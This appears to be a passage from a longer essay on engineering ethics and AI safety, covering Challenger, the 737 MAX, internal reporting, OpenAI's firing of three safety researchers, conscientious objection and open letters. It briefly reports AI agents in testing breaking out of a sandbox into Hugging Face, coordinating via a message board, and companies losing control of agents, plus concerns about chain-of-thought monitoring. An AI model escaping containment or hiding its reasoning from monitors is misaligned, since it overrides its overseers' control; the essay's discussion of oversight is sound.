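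Some of the findings against Duncan and Gillum did not depend on difficult engineering. Duncan vouched for a connection he had not checked, and Gillum sealed a drawing without making sure anyone had reviewed it. A board could hold AI engineers to the same standard now. It would not have to settle how dangerous AI is before disciplining someone who certified a sandbox as secure without testing it, or who left an alert out of a safety report.

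The small number of employers is another problem. A structural engineer who falls out with one firm can find work at thousands of others, while a researcher who wants to train the largest models has only a handful of possible employers and may hesitate to sign a critical report. The same companies employ many of the experts who would have to write the standards and rule on violations. Sharma wants the profession to discipline its own members, but the Hyatt engineer's professional society punished him less severely than the state did. A state board with members from universities and the public would be safer, although it would struggle to keep up with the technology.

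Competition between countries also limits licensing. A rule in one country does not bind engineers elsewhere, and a company could move its training abroad. Governments could require a licensed engineer's signature on any model sold in their market, wherever it was trained. A company that wants American or European customers would find this hard to avoid. But the requirement would not cover dangers that arise before a sale, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

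A narrower rule would adopt only the seal. For each large training run, dangerous test and release, the law would require one named senior engineer with the authority to stop the work to certify that the company had made the checks it promised. That would mean licensing perhaps a few dozen people at each company instead of thousands, and the board would judge their honesty and diligence rather than their theories of alignment. The researcher with the worrying test results could also report them to someone who could not claim that the decision belonged to somebody else.

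## Raising a safety concern inside the organisation

An engineer who sees a danger usually tells a manager first. This demands less of the engineer than refusing the work or resigning, and the people who hear the concern can often fix the problem. But managers can also understand a warning and overrule it within an hour, as happened the night before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### Challenger

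The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol had built. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and cold made them stiff and slow to close the gap. A presidential commission led by William Rogers reconstructed what Thiokol and NASA had known.

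Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, examined boosters from a launch in January 1985, when the joint was at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet, and found that soot had blown past the first ring. On 31 July he wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, that failure of the joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and would cost lives. He asked for a dedicated team, which Thiokol set up but gave little support. In October Bob Ebeling, a manager working on the problem, began a report with the word "HELP!"

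On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning implied a joint temperature of about 29°F. Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon preparing charts, and that evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers in Florida and Alabama. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the joint below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, said the data did not support the limit and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line to reconsider, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and got no response. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then said they had to make a management decision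 and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted unanimously to launch, without the engineers taking part in the vote.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would normally have signed the company's approval to launch Challenger. He refused, so a vice president in Utah signed it and faxed it to NASA. McDonald kept arguing against the launch after the call with NASA ended. The NASA officials with the final say did not learn before the launch that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

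Both men told the commission what had happened, and Thiokol took away much of their work. After members of Congress protested, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, and he stayed with the company until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly was cut off from colleagues and NASA. He went on sick leave that summer, never returned, and spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

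### Why the warning failed

Lund later told the commission that he had ended up trying to prove that the joint would fail, and couldn't. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove the opposite with incomplete data and a few hours to prepare, so any uncertainty counted in favour of launching.

Their charts made this harder. They concentrated on the seven flights that had come back with damaged joints, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the twenty flights launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the case a little because the commission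 chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the evidence is still far stronger than anything the engineers showed NASA. Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two colleagues argued in 2002 that the engineers did not have the temperatures for every flight that night, so blaming their charts is partly unfair.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the problem back several years. The rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When they first did, engineers studied the damage, found a margin of safety and accepted it. Worse damage on a later flight seemed only slightly beyond what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. She disagreed with the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with lives, since on her evidence nearly everyone followed the rules, and Thiokol's engineers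 had themselves approved earlier flights with damaged rings. Boisjoly therefore had to persuade people that a condition they had all approved several times was now unacceptable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. A committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation in September 2020.

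Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals to act, the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force of the turn, and it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the force signal and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. The aircraft carried two angle sensors, but MCAS read only one of them on any flight. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had asked by email whether a single failed sensor could set it off. Years earlier one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not pass this on to the regulator. (Prosecutors later tried one of its pilots, Mark Forkner, for misleading the regulator, and a jury acquitted him.)

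Ed Pierson, a senior manager at a Boeing factory near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Exhausted staff were finishing aircraft out of sequence to meet the schedule, and he asked the company to stop the line. The two men met, but Boeing continued production. Pierson wrote to the chief executive after the first 737 MAX crash, and to the board in February 2019, weeks before the second crash.

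Pierson warned about workmanship, although he is often described as the man who predicted the crashes. Investigators blamed MCAS, the sensors, maintenance and training, but he still thinks production faults contributed. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the flight deck, raised a concern closer to the cause. He said managers had rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed, already fitted to the Boeing 787, because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require. Such a system might have detected the bad sensor, but Ewbank did not file his internal ethics complaint until 2019, after both crashes. In a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who did safety checks on the regulator's behalf, also described in the House report, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

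No single person at Boeing seems to have explained the whole danger of the 737 MAX to someone who could stop it. Thiokol's engineers did explain the danger of launching Challenger to people who could stop the launch, but they were overruled.

### A warning that worked

In 1978 William LeMessurier, one of America's leading structural engineers, discovered a flaw in a skyscraper he had designed. The 59-storey Citicorp Center in Manhattan stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. After a question from a student, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of diagonal winds on the building. He had also learned that the builders had bolted the joints of its steel frame instead of welding them as he had originally specified. He concluded that a storm as strong as New York sees about once in sixteen years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that damped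 its swaying.

According to Joe Morgenstern's 1995 account in the *New Yorker*, LeMessurier considered saying nothing, and even suicide. Instead he told the architect, the insurers and then Citicorp's leaders, who believed him. Welders worked at night for about two months, fixing steel plates over the joints. During that time a hurricane approached the coast and then turned away. The parties kept the danger from the public, including nearby residents, for seventeen years.

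LeMessurier had advantages that Boisjoly lacked. He ran his own firm, so nobody could overrule his warning before it reached the building's owner. He brought Citicorp a diagnosis, a probability of collapse, and a repair that cost a few million dollars and could be done while the building stayed in use. An AI researcher who wants to stop a training run usually has none of these advantages.

His warning may also have been wrong. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since reanalysed the wind loads and found that diagonal winds threatened the tower less than he had calculated. He was still right to act on what he knew in 1978, but nobody would have learned that his fears were exaggerated if the tower had been left unrepaired and had stood anyway.

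### How many warnings are unfounded?

People remember Boisjoly because Challenger exploded, but they have no reason to remember an engineer who asked for a delay before a flight that went well. The night before the launch, even McDonald gave NASA three reasons to postpone, and only one of them, the cold joints, destroyed the shuttle. The others were ice on the launch pad and heavy seas that endangered the ships sent to recover the boosters.

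Few good figures exist on how often safety warnings are right. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for employers, has found in recent years that investigators substantiate between 40% and 50% of the reports they close. Most of those reports concern misconduct such as harassment or theft, which is easier to establish than a small chance of disaster, so investigators would probably substantiate a much smaller share of predictions like Boisjoly's.

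A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a day's delay to a launch cost $1 million and losing a shuttle cost $2 billion, not counting the lives of the crew. Delaying would then be worthwhile whenever the warning had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being correct. But engineers working on a complex machine find something to worry about every day, and an organisation that stopped for every concern would never launch. Managers at NASA and Thiokol were used to hearing concerns about parts that then worked.

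A warning should need more evidence when stopping the work would do more damage. A reasonable suspicion should be enough to interrupt a test for a day, since little is lost. Cancelling a model that has taken months to train is expensive and may help a less careful rival, so it needs a stronger case from people with time to examine the concern.

### What helps a warning succeed

A written warning is harder to forget or soften than a conversation. It should identify the danger, what the writer saw, which work should stop and what would make it safe to resume. Boisjoly's memo did most of this but set no temperature limit. Thiokol proposed the 53°F limit only on the eve of the Challenger launch, when it looked like a rule invented to stop one flight.

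The warning also has to reach a named person who must decide what to do about it and give reasons. At NASA, the objection stopped two levels below the people who could cancel the launch, and each manager could assume that someone else had considered it.

A channel outside the chain of command helps when the manager is part of the problem. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and hazards confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, which has agreed not to use the reports for punishment and usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. At American nuclear plants, any worker can take a concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's on-site inspectors. The Commission also investigates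 claims that a plant has punished someone for doing so.

Some workers can also stop a job themselves. The US Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, requires its contractors to let workers stop work if they discover a serious hazard and use the power responsibly. On an aircraft carrier, anyone on the flight deck can signal that it is unsafe to land, and the approaching aircraft goes round again. These powers work because the stop is short and a supervisor then takes over the decision. Work resumes only after someone has shown that it is safe, which is the reverse of the burden of proof that Boisjoly faced.

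### Reporting inside AI companies

By November 2025 most leading AI companies had rules for internal reporting, but few of these rules were public. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, xAI and Anthropic said they had unpublished policies, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer.

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. Its Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies, and a revised version sets out a procedure for AI safety concerns separate from the one for misconduct. These measures provide two of the features above, a written route and one that bypasses the manager.

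The policy's promise not to retaliate depends on the company's willingness to keep it. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights in the United States, where most technology companies can dismiss staff at will. It also cites research which found that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because most people tell their employer first and would make up most of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

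Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which relies on the *New York Times* for this exchange. If the account is right, the employees gave a specific warning to people with the power to act, but the schedule took priority, as it did at Boeing.

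The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June already had the authority to stop it. A stop-work rule would have helped only if it had halted the test by default until somebody explained why supposedly isolated agents had a message board. OpenAI has since said that its new monitoring tools, run over the old records, flagged the attack more than thirty hours in advance. This is encouraging, but like stories about Boisjoly, it describes only a warning that proved right. The tools' value also depends on how often they raise alarms about harmless tests, because staff who receive too many will start to ignore them.

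There are signs that deviance could become normal here too. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major laboratory has had the same problem and that it has been open about its own. If both statements are true, the problem is common enough that engineers could come to accept it.

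### The three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's study of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped run the programme that sets out the evidence that a model is safe.

All three had already spoken out. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects their earlier posts, including one in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

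Their main worry was that companies were losing the ability to monitor their models. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and staff can check these for signs of deception. The records helped OpenAI work out what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Newer designs might do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated in the *Hindustan Times*, describes how the dispute developed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before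 sharing the proposal with him.

On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

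On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denying that they were behind the leak. They argued that the article had damaged their own work on an agreement between companies. Their accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them differ from one person to the next:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
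|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

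The letter asked OpenAI to give outside assessors the access it had promised in September, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement from its research leaders, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter on monitoring. The company told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once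 and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. It later told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. All three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to *The Information*. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin argued that the stated reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed for each person, even though the meetings were simultaneous. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since one leak inquiry could find different violations by different people. Researchers who campaign for outside scrutiny also talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so a company will suspect them first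 when a secret gets out. OpenAI could therefore have sincerely fired them over information and still have deterred others from raising safety concerns.

OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect. Anthropic, which has promised METR access like an employee's, also withholds its models' designs because they might leak. But an employer that dismisses safety staff for secret reasons is asking everyone else to trust it, and protected channels are meant to reduce the need for that trust. OpenAI could show the evidence to an independent reviewer without publishing it. The House Democrats asked the company to explain what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions a similar dispute from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking what he described as a harmless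 brainstorming document.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. This partly answered the letter's first request, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that all three researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Under the terms, if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An engineer who wants to tell Apollo about a danger her managers have dismissed may still have to do so with their knowledge.

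## Refusing to do part of the work

An engineer whose managers have overruled her warning can still refuse to do the work herself. This is conscientious objection, which means openly refusing a task on moral grounds, without necessarily leaving the job. The American philosopher John Rawls, who called it conscientious refusal, distinguished it from civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, civil disobedience is public, non-violent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy by appealing to the majority's sense of justice. An objector, such as a pacifist who will not join the army, refuses a direct order and need not be trying to change anyone's mind. Rawls also distinguished objection from evasion, in which people hide their refusal, as Glover's scientist does by taking a weapons job and working as slowly as possible.

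Rawls was writing about citizens and governments, whereas an engineer who refuses her manager usually breaks no law and at worst breaches her contract. His distinction still affects what counts as success. If her manager gives the task to somebody else, she has succeeded if she only wanted to keep out of something she thinks wrong, but failed if she wanted to stop the work.

A researcher can refuse a single task and keep the rest of her job. Bloomberg reported that in 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature. Refusing a whole project usually means asking for a transfer. Refusing a field is harder, because someone who won't help make AI more capable at all can hardly remain a pre-training researcher.

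### Wiener's missile paper

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a paper on controlled missiles for the American government. When a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy, he refused and published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima nobody could treat sharing scientific information as innocent, and that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He acknowledged that his protest was only "pro forma", since the government owned the paper and could supply it, but he welcomed the chance to raise the moral issue. He also did not expect to publish any more work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do harm.

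Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use, and noted that Wiener knew this. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener wrote that scientists who suppressed the new technology would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He preferred to explain it to the public and to work in fields remote from war, such as physiology. Missile research, the field he had refused to work in, continued without him.

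### The boycott of missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to invent a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, became the largest federal research programme, and in 1984 its managers opened an office to recruit universities. In the summer of 1985 physicists at Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" (reproduced by APS). The signatories thought the programme was dangerous and argued that taking its money would give it scientific respectability.

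By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In the country's top 20 physics departments, 57% of the faculty signed.

James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said the pledge would have no impact because the vast majority of signers worked in fields irrelevant to SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The programme also had plenty of other applicants. A spokesman said that early in 1986 the division that dealt with universities had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals and could fund 10% of them. The boycott would have had to remove nine in ten of these proposals before any money went unspent. The boycott probably lowered the quality of the applicants.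 Ionson had wanted the most brilliant minds in the country, but after many of them refused, he said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one, according to a 1988 article in the magazine Science for the People.

The boycott may have mattered more in Congress, which gave the programme $3.5 billion for 1987 when Reagan had asked for $5.35 billion, according to Physics Today. (Richard Scribner, writing in *The Scientist*, puts the request at $4.8 billion.) The $3.5 billion was still more than three times what the programme had started with in 1984. Congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott was one of several influences, along with critical technical studies and weapons scientists' doubts, and that they could not measure its share.

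The pledge was stricter than the views of most physicists. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 54% thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But respondents favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the boycotters' worries about SDI but warned against pressuring colleagues who wanted to do the research.

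Scientists at government and company laboratories generally didn't sign the pledge. A professor who turned down SDI money could apply for a different grant, but laboratory staff had little control over their funding, and for some, signing would have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, about 2,100 of them signed a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Staff at frontier AI companies are in much the same position as the laboratory scientists.

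### Project Maven and the contracts of 2026

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. After staff found out in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

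Google's staff achieved more than Wiener or the physicists by changing their employer's policy, but they did not stop Maven. Other contractors continued it, and the American military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google also removed its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with their governments.

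In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By 27 February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter backing those limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signatories by 10 March. Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

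In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although more than 600 employees objected. The reported terms exclude domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no right to veto the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*.

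The people who signed these letters were asking their executives to refuse, and they had less work of their own to refuse than their predecessors in 2018. Maven needed engineers to build a system for drone footage, whereas the 2026 deals mostly gave the Pentagon access to general models that the companies had already built. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, worked on routing electricity through power grids, so she had no military task to turn down. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

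Some of her colleagues in London want a formal right to decline projects on moral grounds, and have made it one of their demands in a campaign for union recognition. In an April vote of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind, 98% backed seeking recognition, though a vote of union members is weak evidence of what other staff think. DeepMind declined to recognise the union voluntarily. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December the organisers expected that 1,200 people would soon be able to vote.

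Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that British law limits a union's influence to matters like working conditions. If staff won the ballot, Google would have to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday, but could still decline to discuss which projects people work on. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), an account sympathetic to the organisers, reports that management is already taking this position.

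### What the law protects

Doctors and nurses have the strongest legal right to refuse. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection decline to take part in abortions, except when treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s forbid federally funded institutions from punishing health staff who refuse to assist with abortions or sterilisations. They also protect staff at institutions with federal biomedical grants who refuse on moral grounds to take part in research. This last protection is probably the closest existing model for AI, but it is weak in practice because a federal appeals court held in 2010 that a nurse could not sue under the amendments, which leaves enforcement to the government.

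Workers in any industry can sometimes refuse dangerous work. In 1974 two men at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen that a colleague had recently fallen through to his death. Whirlpool sent them home without pay, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. The regulation applies only if workers reasonably fear death or serious injury to themselves, have no reasonable alternative and have no time to call an inspector. British law also covers steps to protect "other persons", and a tribunal ruled in 1999 that this could include a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. But the danger must be serious and imminent, so the law might protect a DeepMind engineer who refused to keep running an agent that was breaking into a hospital's computer systems, but almost certainly not one who feared what a model might lead to in five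 years.

Outside these exceptions, most American employers can dismiss staff at will, for any reason the law does not forbid. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, but training a model that might be dangerous is generally legal. New Jersey's highest court considered a similar case in 1980. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, had refused to work on trials of a children's medicine because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee who refused, but it ruled against Pierce because scientists disagreed about the danger and because research would become chaotic if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went ahead. An AI company could make the same two arguments.

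Religious discrimination law may also protect some refusals. American employers must try to accommodate sincerely held religious beliefs, which can include non-religious moral convictions. In 2026 a Unitarian software engineer and a humanist university administrator each won permission not to use AI at work, according to National Law Review's *When Use of Artificial Intelligence Conflicts With Employees’ Sincerely Held Religious Beliefs*. *The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) notes that neither case set a precedent, because the employers agreed to the requests. Neither employee was being asked to build AI. A court might also treat the belief that a model could kill everyone as a prediction about safety, which this law does not protect.

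### What a conscience clause for AI staff would need

No country seems to give AI researchers a specific right to refuse work on moral grounds. A law or a company contract could create one, and medical practice suggests what it would have to settle:

| Question | Medical precedent | Possible rule at a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as taking part? | Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that midwives could refuse hands-on work but not the supervision of others | List the tasks, such as weakening a model's refusals for a test, and include approving them |
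| When can nobody refuse? | When a patient's life is at stake | While staff are containing an escaped model |
| What must the objector prove? | That the objection is sincere | The same, in a short written statement, without having to prove that the danger is real |
| What happens to the objector? | Federally funded American hospitals may not sack or demote them | Other work, with no loss of pay, shares or promotion |
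| Who settles disputes? | Courts or government agencies | An arbiter from outside the company |

A company would also need a rule for what happens when many people refuse the same task. Managers could quietly replace them with colleagues who don't mind. The clause would then protect the objectors' consciences but remove the most worried people from the most dangerous work. To prevent this, the company could report the number of refusals and the reasons for them to its board, and to outside assessors if it has them. If six of the eight people asked to run a test refuse, the board needs to know before managers give the test to someone else.

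### When refusing changes anything

A few people can stop a project by refusing to work on it only if hardly anyone else has their skills. If twenty people at a company can do a job that needs five, the work can go ahead until sixteen of them refuse. In 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists declared that they would not help to make atomic weapons. Scarce skills may explain why some people remember them as so effective. Science for the People credits them with stopping the government's project, although West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make such weapons on its own territory.

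Maven was easier to stop than most projects. It was a single contract that staff could identify and the public could understand, thousands of employees objected, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers who might not want to join a military contractor. By 2026 the other large companies had signed similar deals, and the Pentagon had shown that it would punish a company that refused. Google had also fired 28 employees in 2024 who protested against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. DeepMind's researchers still have some leverage. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them and has had no layoffs in years.

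Work that contributes to catastrophic risk is harder to refuse than work on a military contract, because the risk comes from general research. The same improvement in pre-training can help a model write software, find security flaws and do AI research. An engineer who objects to all of it would in effect be refusing to work in the field. One alternative is a "research strike", which DeepMind staff have considered. They would keep their jobs but withhold work likely to significantly improve Gemini, Google's main AI model. They want to use it against military contracts, but it would suit engineers with a general fear about AI at least as well.

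Some tasks add to the danger in an identifiable way, such as running hacking tests on a model with weakened refusals, designing a model whose reasoning nobody can read, or giving agents control over the training of their successors. An engineer can refuse these tasks, and she will probably do better if she attaches a condition that her managers can meet. For example, she might say that she won't start a hacking test until someone outside the team has tried to break out of the sandbox. This delays the test by a few days, which the company may prefer to an argument. If her manager gives the test to someone else, she can tell that person why she refused.

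## Signing an open letter or a pledge

A company can usually find someone else to do a task that one engineer refuses, but it would struggle if hundreds refused together. People who might join such a refusal need to know how many colleagues agree with them, and signing an open letter or pledge is one way to find out. How much the signers commit to depends on the wording.

Someone who signs a statement of belief tells the public what they think. Someone who signs a request asks others, usually a government or a group of companies, to act. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI staff asked their employers to let them speak out, was a request. Someone who signs a pledge promises something about their own future conduct. Newspapers tend to call all three open letters, but a pledge is the only one its signers can break. People who sign a request can carry on working as before, whatever answer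 they get.

| Date | Signers | Text in a few words | Type | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Eleven American biologists | We are putting off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment; please join us | Pledge and request | Biologists observed the halt |
| February 1975 | About 140 people at the Asilomar conference | Resume most experiments, with precautions to match the risk | Request, partly to themselves | US funding rules in 1976 |
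| January 2017 | Over 1,000 AI researchers and others | 23 Asilomar AI Principles | Belief | California's legislature endorsed them; competition grew |
| July 2018 | About 160 organisations and 2,400 people | We will not help to develop or use lethal autonomous weapons | Pledge, with a request for laws | Years of UN talks without a treaty |
| March 2023 | Over 1,000 at first, later over 30,000 | Pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Request | No company paused |
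| May 2023 | Over 350, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Belief | More political attention; development continued |
| March 2024 | Over 90 protein scientists | We will buy synthetic DNA only from firms that screen orders | Pledge | A similar US rule for grant holders, later sent back for revision |
| October 2025 | Over 50,000 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Request | No prohibition |
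| July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies, soon over 1,300 | The US should help to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | Belief and request | Talks and a voluntary accord, neither about pace |

The figure for October 2025 is an early count by the AI Safety Newsletter.

People who signed the Asilomar AI Principles gave up very little. The principles came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, both signed. One principle is that the builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse. Another is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Proving that any signer has broken these principles would be hard, because they don't specify what a particular person must do.

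The 2023 pause letter was much more specific, but few of its signers worked at a company that could train the models it covered, so most were asking other people to pause their work. Elon Musk signed it in the same month that he incorporated xAI, his AI company.

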